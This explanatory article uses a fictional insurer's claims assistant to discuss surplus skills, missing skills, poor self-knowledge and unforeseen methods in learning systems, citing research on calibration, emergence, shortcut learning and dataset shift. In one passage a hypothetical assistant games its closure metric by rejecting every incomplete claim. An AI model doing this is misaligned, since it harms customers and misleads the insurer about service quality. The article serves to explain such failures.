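# The limits of learning machines at work: unneeded and missing skills, weak self-knowledge, and methods nobody asked for

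## What a learning system is and how its limits differ from an employee's

A learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data or feedback rather than from rules written by a programmer. Spam filters, translation programs and chatbots are familiar examples. Businesses now give such systems work that staff used to do, and they need to find out whether a system can do the job and will keep to it. Unlike ordinary software, a learning system has no hand-written rules for anyone to read. Its developers train it to do well on a score that only partly matches the job, so it may have skills the job does not need and lack some that it does need. It also has no built-in knowledge of where its competence ends, and it may reach its goal by a method nobody had in mind.

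### How training works

Suppose an insurer wants a program that sorts letters into "water damage" and "everything else". A programmer could write rules for this, starting with a list of phrases such as "burst pipe". A developer who trains a system instead collects several thousand letters that staff have already sorted and has the program predict the category of each. The program contains many adjustable values, called weights. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm scores them against the staff's labels and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. After many thousands of rounds the predictions are usually good, even though nobody has given the program a definition of water damage.

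The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop for today's large systems. In these systems, the weights are the strengths of connections between layers of simple processing units, and the patterns each layer picks out emerge from training.

A language model is a learning system that produces text after training on a very large amount of it. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months. In post-training, they refine it with chosen examples or with rewards, which may come from people who rate its answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a payment system.

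Training strengthens any behaviour that raises the score, including shortcuts the developer would have ruled out had anyone thought of them. The score covers only the cases in the training material. On other cases, the weights may produce excellent or poor behaviour.

### Skill, tendency and permission

A fictional insurer installs a claims assistant, an agent that runs on a language model rented from a provider. The assistant reads each claim under €1,000, with its invoices and photographs, then pays it, rejects it or passes it to a member of staff. Passing a case to a person is called a handover.

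The insurer can ask whether the assistant is able to read a garage's handwritten invoice, what it tends to do when half the invoice is illegible, and whether it has permission to open a customer's medical file or write to the garage. The first question is about ability, the second about tendency, and the third about permission. People often treat all three as one question about what the system "does", but the answers depend on different things, and a problem with each needs a different remedy.

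*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". It also separates competence, which is having a skill, from performance, which is showing it on a given occasion. If an insurer's AI assistant misreads a handwritten invoice, the mistake alone doesn't show whether the assistant lacks the skill. It may be unable to read the handwriting, in which case the insurer needs a better model. Or it may be able to read the handwriting but have failed under the instructions it had, in which case better instructions may be enough.

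*Tendency.* Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group. It could produce the best allocation and regularly does not. They also point out a formal difference. More skill never hurts, whereas a tendency can be too weak or too strong. In the standard model from educational testing, the chance of success on a task is

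P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the task and a the steepness of the curve. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and it only rises from there. For a tendency, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit, and rescale the product so that its peak is 1. Success is then likely only inside a band. Caution in the claims assistant works like this. With too little of it the assistant pays doubtful claims, and with too much it hands over nearly everything and saves the insurer no work.

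One of the four tendencies they measured is answering about things the system does not know, which matters a lot to an insurer. They used standing instructions of varying strength to push twelve models up and down each scale. In most cases the measured tendency closely followed the instructions, but in some it did not, and one small model stayed reticent even when told to overreach. The models also had widely different starting points, so two models of similar skill could treat the same doubtful claim very differently. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to more tendencies. This research is still new, and most of its test questions are artificial.

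*Permission.* A system can use a skill only where it has the means, which *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls affordances. In its example, a model that is skilled at corresponding by email cannot do so without access to an email system. Unlike skill and tendency, permission is the insurer's decision. The assistant's intended bounds are the actions, data and situations that the insurer has decided it may deal with. A written instruction to stay out of medical files sets such a bound, but whether the assistant keeps to it depends on its tendencies. The insurer can make access to the files impossible by withholding the password.

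Regulators use much the same division. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has providers examine a model's propensities and affordances as well as its capabilities. The code is about grave risks such as chemical weapons, but the division also applies when the stakes are lower.

### Three limits

The first limit is that the system's skills do not match its job. The model behind the claims assistant learned from all kinds of text, so it can probably write a sonnet or a computer program, and could perhaps draft a convincing false invoice. These are surplus skills, which the job does not need. The assistant may also be unreliable at noticing that two photographs show the same dent. This is a missing skill, one that the job needs but the system cannot perform reliably.

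Self-knowledge is separate from skill. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) treats it as an engineering task for unmanned vehicles, which would have to recognise their own "competency boundaries". The paper's framework computes a confidence score from several factors, including how well the vehicle interpreted its orders and how well its internal model fits the real world. An ordinary language model has no comparable component. When asked for its confidence, it generates a percentage the same way it generates any other text, and training ties that percentage only loosely to its actual success rate.

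An unrequested method is a way of reaching the goal that the people who set the task did not foresee. If the insurer scores the assistant on the share of claims it closes within a day, the assistant might come to reject every claim with a missing attachment, because the customer then files again and the insurer records two closed claims instead of one slow one. These rejections would make the service worse while raising the score. An unforeseen method can also be good. By comparing invoices across customers, which nobody asked it to do, the assistant might expose a garage that bills the same repair twice.

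### Where the comparison with an employee breaks down

Much of this is true of people as well. A new claims handler has abilities and gaps that the job description does not reveal. Many people overrate themselves, and staff on a bonus scheme have sometimes found methods that management did not intend. Testing the assistant at the start and then putting it on probation, like a recruit, is therefore a natural response, but it relies on assumptions about people that do not apply to the assistant.

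One of them concerns tests. When a candidate passes an examination in policy wording, the employer infers other abilities that it did not cover, such as noticing that a repair bill predates the accident. This is reasonable because in people these abilities tend to occur together. OECD's *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence* explains that the inference fails for machines because the designers of human tests take basic abilities for granted and leave them out. The chapter's examples include a program that could say what happens to the particles of an iron block when it melts but might not be able to say whether one can fold a watermelon, and a translation program that wrote good French but could not answer a question in French. These examples date from around 2020, and current language models converse in French without difficulty. The chapter's advice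 not to judge such systems by the yardsticks for human job applicants is less dated.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a test made for people is valid for a model only if the model misunderstands things in the ways people do. Across literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, it found that models often appeared to understand concepts they did not, even when they scored well on standard tests. The insurer's acceptance test therefore has to check the neighbouring skills one by one.

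The employee comparison also assumes that different workers make different mistakes. If one of ten handlers misreads dental invoices and the other nine do not, a second opinion from a colleague can help. Ten copies of the assistant have the same weights, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) traces the formal version of this concern to Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 work: if every institution uses the same model, the errors become perfectly correlated and the benefit of having several decision-makers disappears.

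Measured correlations are lower than that, though still high. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had copies of one model answer the same 50 forecasting questions. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 identical ones. At that level, ten copies carry about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters, and a market of ten copies did no better than one copy alone. Some variation remains because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A second copy will therefore catch an occasional slip, but it is a poor check on a fault that came from training. Human handlers who learned from the same bad manual also share faults, though to a much smaller degree.

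An assistant's abilities can change overnight when the provider updates the model, whereas an employee's change slowly. An update that improves average performance can still make the assistant fail at tasks it used to handle. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small, freely downloadable models. Average accuracy rose by between 4 and 20 percentage points in the five main pairs. On one set of coding tasks, the old versions had solved between 121 and 296 problems, and each new version failed between 17 and 40 of the problems its predecessor had solved. In another test, the old version of one model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the new version chose the howler monkey. These models are far smaller than the ones an insurer would probably rent, so the rates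 may not transfer.

Commercial models also show signs of the problem. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual test, found that one version of Anthropic's Claude returned JavaScript where the task required Python, and that a database function which passed every check one day failed a security check the next. It attributes this to a silent change by the provider, though random variation might produce the same result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A test of skill could easily miss such a change in tendency.

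A provider may change a model without warning the customer. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model a provider serves may no longer be the one its published evaluations describe. An insurer that tested its assistant in March may be running a somewhat different one in May. Contracts offer only limited protection. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports that OpenAI's minimum notice for retiring a model is generally six months, but about two weeks for preview versions. OpenAI's terms also let it update its services, though the customer may terminate the contract if functionality drops materially.

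### Measuring self-knowledge

If the assistant states a percentage chance that each decision is right, the insurer can compare those percentages with how often the decisions are right. A decision counts as right if an experienced handler who reviews the file would have made the same one.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and success rate. If an assistant is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence should succeed. Overconfidence is the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate, when the difference is positive. If the assistant gives 100 claims an 80% chance each and 60 succeed, its overconfidence is 20 points. Because this is an average, it can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the assistant gives 50 claims a 90% chance and another 50 a 50% chance, and 35 succeed in each group. Its average confidence and success rate are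 both 70%, so its overconfidence is zero, even though it was 20 points too confident in the first group and 20 points not confident enough in the second.

Deciding which claims to hand over requires discrimination as well as calibration. An assistant has discrimination if it gives higher confidence to the claims it gets right than to the ones it gets wrong. An assistant that attaches 80% confidence to every claim, and is right on 80% of them, is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. With any cut-off, the insurer will hand over either every claim or none.

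The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a random success received higher confidence than a random failure, with ties counting as half. Five claims are enough to work one out:

| Claim | Stated confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | success |
| B | 80% | success |
| C | 70% | failure |
| D | 60% | success |
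| E | 50% | failure |

Pairing each of the three successes with each of the two failures gives six pairs. The success has the higher confidence in five of them, all except D against C, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 1 would mean perfect sorting, and 0.5 is the result of guessing, which the assistant that gives 80% for everything would also get. The average confidence in the table is 70% and the success rate is 60%, so the assistant is also overconfident by 10 points. If it halved all five percentages, the AUROC would stay at 0.83, but the average confidence would fall to 35%, far below the success rate.

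Sheng and Lu tested whether low confidence in the old version of a model predicted which correct answers an update would break. On a large multiple-choice test, the AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.84 for the five main pairs, which is useful. On one set of coding problems it was between 0.44 and 0.64, not far from the 0.5 expected from guessing. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a program to predict which questions a model would answer correctly. The average AUROC for models under neutral instructions was 0.673 when the program used information about the skills each question demanded, and adding information about tendencies raised it modestly to 0.693.

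*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested how well language models predict their own success on programming tasks. All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Overconfidence is the easier fault for the insurer to handle. If the assistant's confidence is always about 20 points too high, and past results show it, staff can raise the cut-off for handover to match. They can't fix poor discrimination this way, because no cut-off can separate good decisions from bad ones if the assistant is equally confident in both.

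## How a system acquires skills its job does not need

The claims assistant's surplus skills come from the same process as its useful ones. During training, no developer lists the skills the system should have, so it may develop any ability that improves its score. For example, according to a CSET explainer, nobody enters the fact that apples grow on trees into a language model, but a trained model can state it.

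### From a lower error to an unplanned skill

The program that sorts the insurer's letters starts with random weights, so its internal calculations pick out nothing in particular. Suppose one of them happens to respond a little more strongly to words about winter. Pipes burst more often in a frost, so this response slightly improves the predictions, and the training algorithm strengthens it. After enough rounds, the program has a usable detector for the season that nobody asked for. Researchers call such a detector a feature, and the algorithm keeps any feature that lowers the error.

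Sorting letters is a narrow task that rewards only a few features. Pre-training a language model rewards many more, because the model is scored only on how well it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), but across broad data. To predict the total on an invoice, the model has to add. To predict the next line of a computer program, it needs the rules of the programming language and some idea of what the program is for. When someone on a forum complains about the drive to work, the words that follow depend partly on where the writer lives, so a model that picks up hints about places makes slightly fewer errors. CSET notes that prediction improves smoothly as developers add data, weights and computing power, and that performance on all kinds of other tasks tends to improve with it.

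These abilities also share parts. A feature that responds to signs of pain can help a model predict the next word in a novel, a medical forum or a letter of complaint. The model can then use that feature for a new task with little or no further training.

Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) tested this sharing directly in *Reading Race*. They trained a network to detect disease from chest X-rays, then removed its last layer, which turns features into a diagnosis, and froze all the other weights so that the features could not change. They then trained a new last layer to predict each patient's self-reported race. They measured how well the network's scores separated one group from the others using the AUROC, where 0.5 would again be guessing. It was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. A second network, which they had trained to recognise individual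 patients, reached between 0.83 and 0.90 in the same test.

So features that had developed for diagnosis also carried information about race. The experiment does not show that the diagnoses depended on that information, although the preprint describes this as likely. Training on disease may not account for all of the 0.86, because even an untrained network passes some information to its last layer. The journal version of the study does not list this experiment.

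### Early cases: medical images and forum posts

The journal version, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), reports what became the best-known case of a machine finding something in images that specialists could not see. In its main experiments, researchers deliberately trained networks to predict race, a task radiologists generally regard as close to impossible. On three chest X-ray collections from about 209,000 patients, the AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, including tests on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. The AUROC was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

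The researchers then looked for a simple explanation and did not find one. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses alone reached 0.61 at best. Age, sex, disease and build together reached 0.65. In most cases, the networks predicted race nearly as well from one ninth of an X-ray as from the whole image. The researchers also filtered out the coarse structure until the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays, and networks trained on those images still predicted race well. However, when the training data had an equal distribution of diseases, the AUROC was only 0.75, which suggests that differences in disease contributed to the predictions to some extent.

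Retinal photographs had produced a similar surprise some years earlier. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) used images from 284,335 patients to study whether a photograph of the back of the eye could help estimate the risk of heart disease. One network predicted sex and smoking, and another predicted age, blood pressure and several other measurements. On new patients, the AUROC was 0.97 for sex and 0.71 for smoking, and the estimates of age were off by a little over three years on average.

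Later studies confirmed that networks can tell sex from retinal photographs, but found that they do so less accurately in new settings. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* (2024) reviews a 2021 study by Korot and colleagues, who built their network with a tool that requires no programming. The network was 86.5% accurate on data like its training data and 78.6% accurate on outside data. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) got the same kind of result with a much smaller training set of diabetic patients, and cites evidence that ophthalmologists cannot do the task above chance. According to *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026), neither maps of the regions that influence the network nor measurements of the retina have established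 what the networks respond to.

The result for race has had a more mixed reception. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained a network on heart ultrasound videos from Stanford and tested it on patients from a Los Angeles hospital. It predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.85, but race with only 0.63 to 0.71. The researchers suspected that the network was partly recognising confounders, which are other characteristics that differ between the groups. To test this, they built training sets in which White patients were mostly men and other patients mostly women. As they increased this imbalance, the network seemed to predict race better, until it did so about as well as it predicted sex. Predictions of race from only a list of each patient's other illnesses had an AUROC of 0.62.

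A model that appears to recognise race may therefore be recognising sex or illness. Duffy and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to X-rays, where the known confounders explain much less. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can also learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

Most of these networks had been trained to predict the attribute, so the experiments mainly show what the data contain and how easily a network can learn it. Language models are a clearer case of unneeded skill. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested nine existing models without training them further. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles, read them, and recorded what they could infer about eight attributes of each writer, such as age, income and place of residence. They then asked the models to infer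 the same attributes from the comments.

GPT-4, the best of the nine models, agreed with the human readers on its first guess in 85.5% of cases. Agreement was highest on sex, at 97.8%, and lowest on income, at 62.5%. The clues were often slight. In one example, the writer complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and GPT-4 named the city. The researchers had no verified facts about the writers, so these figures measure agreement with careful readers, who could also see which forum each comment came from. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% and the largest 66%, as one would expect if the skill comes with general ability.

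By 2026 language models could sometimes identify people from such clues. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues took the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search named 226 of the users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest, so about 90% of the names it gave were right. The researchers write that "this capability comes for free", since they only had to instruct existing agents.

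The 67% success rate probably overstates the danger to people who take care to stay anonymous, because the profiles tested came from people who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. Lermen and colleagues consider these profiles much easier to identify than most. They also tested the agent on 33 interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published in partly redacted form. The agent proposed a name for 11 of the scientists, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct but could not fully verify them.

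### The security skills of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, acquired a consequential surplus skill in finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners, a decision its *System Card* (2026) attributes largely to this skill. According to the same document, the model was trained on a broad mix of public web pages, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Post-training then shaped it into an assistant.

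According to Anthropic's account in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the company did not explicitly train the model to have its security abilities, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". The paper adds that the improvements that make the model better at repairing flaws also make it better at exploiting them. This fits the mechanism of shared features. To repair a flaw, a programmer has to understand what could go wrong because of it, and an attacker needs much of the same understanding.

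Outsiders cannot check the account, because Anthropic keeps the exact training mix private. The word "explicitly" also leaves open the possibility that training taught the skill even if nobody set out to teach it. Public web pages include a lot of writing about computer security, and training on programming tasks rewards a model for noticing bugs.

Carlini and colleagues had asked the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, to build working attacks from flaws in the Firefox browser, which its makers have since repaired. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the new model succeeded 181 times. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also found a step up from earlier models in its own tests, in a field where progress was already fast.

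Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives the most useful outside estimate of the size of the jump. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and plotted the scores of successive models. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. These benchmarks mostly test whether a model can exploit a flaw that someone has already described.

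The evidence is weaker for finding new flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 average in April and 262% more than that average in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the effort, so much of the rise may be due to people looking harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software whose maintainers had already used other AI tools on it. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that the clearest gains in this area were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Claude Mythos 5, which followed in June, improved modestly on Mythos Preview in security benchmarks.

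### Do new skills appear suddenly?

Carlini and colleagues use the word "emerged", which has two meanings in this field. CSET explains that in the older sense, every ability of a neural network is emergent, because developers design only the network's structure and training algorithm. The newer sense is narrower and more alarming, and refers to abilities that appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow.

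Wei and colleagues popularized the newer sense in 2022 with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. Three-digit addition became a standard example. Models below a certain size nearly always failed at it, and somewhat larger ones did well.

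Schaeffer and colleagues objected to the scoring in their 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Many of the tests behind the claim gave a point for a completely correct answer and nothing for a nearly correct one. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for each correct digit, the sudden rise in addition scores became gradual.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then p¹⁰.

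| Chance of getting each token right | Average number right out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the right-hand column stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. When per-token accuracy is 80%, raising it by one percentage point adds about 1.4 points to the chance of a fully correct answer. Raising it from 98% to 99% adds about nine. Real tokens are not independent, since one wrong digit often leads to another, but the general pattern still holds.

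In CSET's account, the two papers look less opposed than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had warned that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual improvement, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not deny that the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters in practice. An invoice total with one wrong digit, for example, is still wrong. The main disagreement is about prediction, and here the case against emergence is incomplete, because Schaeffer and colleagues devised their smoother scores after the jumps were known. A developer who wants a warning has to choose the right partial score beforehand, for a skill that people may not have thought of. Forecasters have a mixed record even on familiar benchmarks. In 2021, researchers in a forecasting contest badly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks a year later, though their next round of forecasts was much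 better.

The Mythos results of 2026 partly support both sides. The rise from two successful attacks to 181 is the kind of all-or-nothing count that Schaeffer and colleagues distrusted. Carlini and colleagues also graded models on a five-step scale of how serious a fault they could trigger in a program. The older models had reached the lowest step in at least 150 cases and the second in about 100, but the third only once each, so there were signs of partial ability beforehand. But Epoch AI attributes much of the seven-month lead to large jumps on a few benchmarks, and some of these do give partial credit. One of them awards up to 16 points for each flaw, and the jump still appeared there. However, these comparisons follow models by release date, and Wei and colleagues' claim was about size, so they cannot settle the original dispute.

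Suppose that drafting a convincing false invoice, a skill an insurer's assistant does not need, takes ten steps. If the assistant gets each step right 80% of the time, it will usually fail. An update that raises the figure to 99% makes it succeed about nine times in ten, although no single step has changed dramatically. A test the assistant failed before the update is therefore poor evidence that it lacks the skill afterwards. Even without an update, a failed test cannot prove that a skill is absent.

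### When a surplus skill helps, and when it becomes a liability

Because language models have general ability, a business can rent one instead of commissioning a separate program for every task. If a claimant writes in Polish, or sends a spreadsheet instead of the expected photograph, the claims assistant can probably cope, even though nobody planned for either. Several of Anthropic's partners got valuable work out of a skill that Anthropic says it never explicitly trained. Epoch AI reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers. The security company Palo Alto Networks estimated that Mythos Preview and similar models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. These firms chose the task themselves, and they employ people who can check whether a reported flaw is real.

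Suppose a customer tells an insurer's claims assistant that she dropped her phone on the way home from Friday prayers, because her hands shake until her morning tablets start to work. She hasn't named an illness or an ethnic group, but a current language model could make a fair guess at both. The insurer needs neither to decide whether the policy covers a cracked screen.

The assistant might put its guess in the case notes. The insurer would then hold a sensitive statement about a customer that the customer never made and that may be false. Staab and colleagues point out that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, and that this definition covers all eight attributes in their study.

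The guess might also influence the decision without appearing in the notes, which is harder to deal with. Gichoya and colleagues warn that if a network misread the scans of Black patients because it had recognised their race, radiologists could not tell from the images. A claims handler can at least read the customer's letter, but may not realise how much it reveals. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) showed short texts to 240 people in the United States and asked what a language model could infer from them. The participants did only a little better than chance.

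It is less certain that systems use such information in their decisions than that they have it. Gichoya and colleagues did not measure any new disparity in treatment. They cite earlier work in which X-ray models wrongly classified Black patients and women as healthy more often than White patients and men, and infer that recognition of race plays a part. That is plausible, but other causes could produce the same gap. They recommend that developers compare a system's performance across groups defined by race, sex and age. An insurer could do the same with its rejection rates, but only if it knows its customers' ethnicity, and many insurers will have good reasons not to ask.

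Deleting the obvious details only partly helps. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial tool that blanks out names, places, dates and similar items. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%, which is still high given that the tool had removed every place name it could detect. The tool helped most where the writer had stated the attribute openly. In the hardest cases, where the clue was in slang or context, accuracy across the attributes fell only from 69.2% to 61.5%.

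Developers can try to remove the skill itself, but this is difficult without damaging skills that the job needs, because the skills share features. The knowledge of places that might let an insurer's assistant infer a claimant's origins also lets it notice that a man with a flat in Lyon has described a flood in Lille. The insurer would want the assistant to use this knowledge to check the claim, but not to infer the claimant's origins. The insurer therefore has to decide which inferences may affect which kind of claim, rather than sort skills into good and bad ones. A claimant's illness is irrelevant to a claim for a cracked screen, but it may be the whole reason for a claim for a cancelled holiday, and the assistant then has to read about it.

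The danger of other surplus skills depends mainly on the assistant's tools. Its ability to write computer programs matters little while it cannot run them. If the insurer later adds a tool that runs programs, perhaps so that the assistant can open unusual file types, it can use the skill immediately, without any change to the model.

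## Why skills the job needs can be missing despite good test scores

Training can leave a system without skills the job needs, and the usual test may not expose the gaps. Developers normally split their data at random, train the system on one part and test it on the rest. A high test score means that the system has not simply memorised the training cases. But the test cases come from the same customers, cameras and months, so a faulty rule that happens to work on the training cases will probably work on the test cases too.

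### Shortcut learning

A system can reach the right answers by relying on a cue that merely accompanies them. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a decision rule a shortcut if it does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions, such as everyday use. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the shapes changed corners, it still classified them by position and got them wrong. Shape and position had predicted the answer equally well during training, so the training had not favoured shape.

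The same thing happens with real data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two American institutions. About 34% of the images from one showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. The AUROC was 0.93 on new images from the same institutions and 0.82 on images from a third. The researchers also found that a network could identify which of the two institutions an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. A network could therefore score well without examining the lungs, since ranking the images only by their institution's pneumonia rate gives an AUROC of 0.86.

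Suppose the insurer trains its claims assistant further on past decisions, and most of the forged invoices its staff caught were scans because one gang used a scanner. The assistant could score well in both training and the test by distrusting scans, without learning to recognise forgeries as the job requires. At work, it would then reject claims from honest customers who scan their paperwork and pay for forgeries photographed with a phone.

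### Underspecification

Several rules often fit the training data equally well, and chance may decide which one a system learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on data held back for testing. The models may differ only because they started from different random weights.

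The paper introduces the problem with a simple model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected people grows roughly as

I(t) = I₀ · e^((β − 1/D)t)

where I₀ is the number infected at the start, β is the number of people each infected person infects per day, and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts therefore fix only the difference β − 1/D. If β is 0.5 and D is 4, the difference is 0.25. If β is 0.35 and D is 10, it is also 0.25. Both versions fit the early counts equally well, and both would pass a test on held-back counts from the same weeks. But in the first, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 36%.

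In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the random elements of the training differed between copies. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tried pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. On these, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Current models are far better at such sentences, but the experiment shows that models with nearly equal test scores can differ widely in the skills they have learned.

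D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in medical imaging. They trained several networks to detect diabetic eye disease and tested them on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. Networks that scored almost the same on the ordinary test differed much more on pictures from the new camera. They recommend stress tests aimed at the properties that matter in use. For the insurer, that means writing cases on which the competing rules give different answers, such as a genuine invoice that arrives as a scan. Adding more ordinary cases would not help.

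### Distribution shift and the Epic sepsis model

A rule that works for the training cases can fail when the cases change. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it handles at work. For example, the insurer might start selling policies in another country, or a hard winter might cause a kind of pipe damage that was rare in the training years. The assistant's success rate could then fall even though the assistant hadn't changed.

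Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, offered a model that used those records to recalculate each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Hundreds of hospitals used the model. Epic had developed it on about 405,000 patient visits at three health systems and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

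Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an AUROC of 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which only 843 involved sepsis. Staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case, and the model missed two thirds of the cases. A warning would have been most useful for patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, but the model flagged such patients in only 183 stays.

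Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. The objection is fair as it applies to the number of alerts, since a different threshold would have changed the balance between false alarms and missed cases. But changing the threshold does not affect the AUROC, so it could not have raised the AUROC from 0.63 to Epic's own figures.

The model may also have relied on a shortcut. According to the health news site STAT, one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. Such an order predicts sepsis mostly because the doctor already suspects it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested the model at Michigan again in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). Its AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but close to 0.5, the level of guessing, for predictions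 made before doctors had begun to act.

The pandemic then changed the mix of patients as well. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that Michigan switched the model off in April 2020 because this change was setting off spurious alerts. In a separate study of 24 hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that the share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21% as COVID-19 arrived.

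In October 2022, STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed its definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Nobody has worked out how much of the original gap came from each cause. But hospitals could have found the gap without knowing its causes, by running the model silently on their own patients for a few months and comparing its alerts with what happened to those patients.

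### Why a skill profile is uneven

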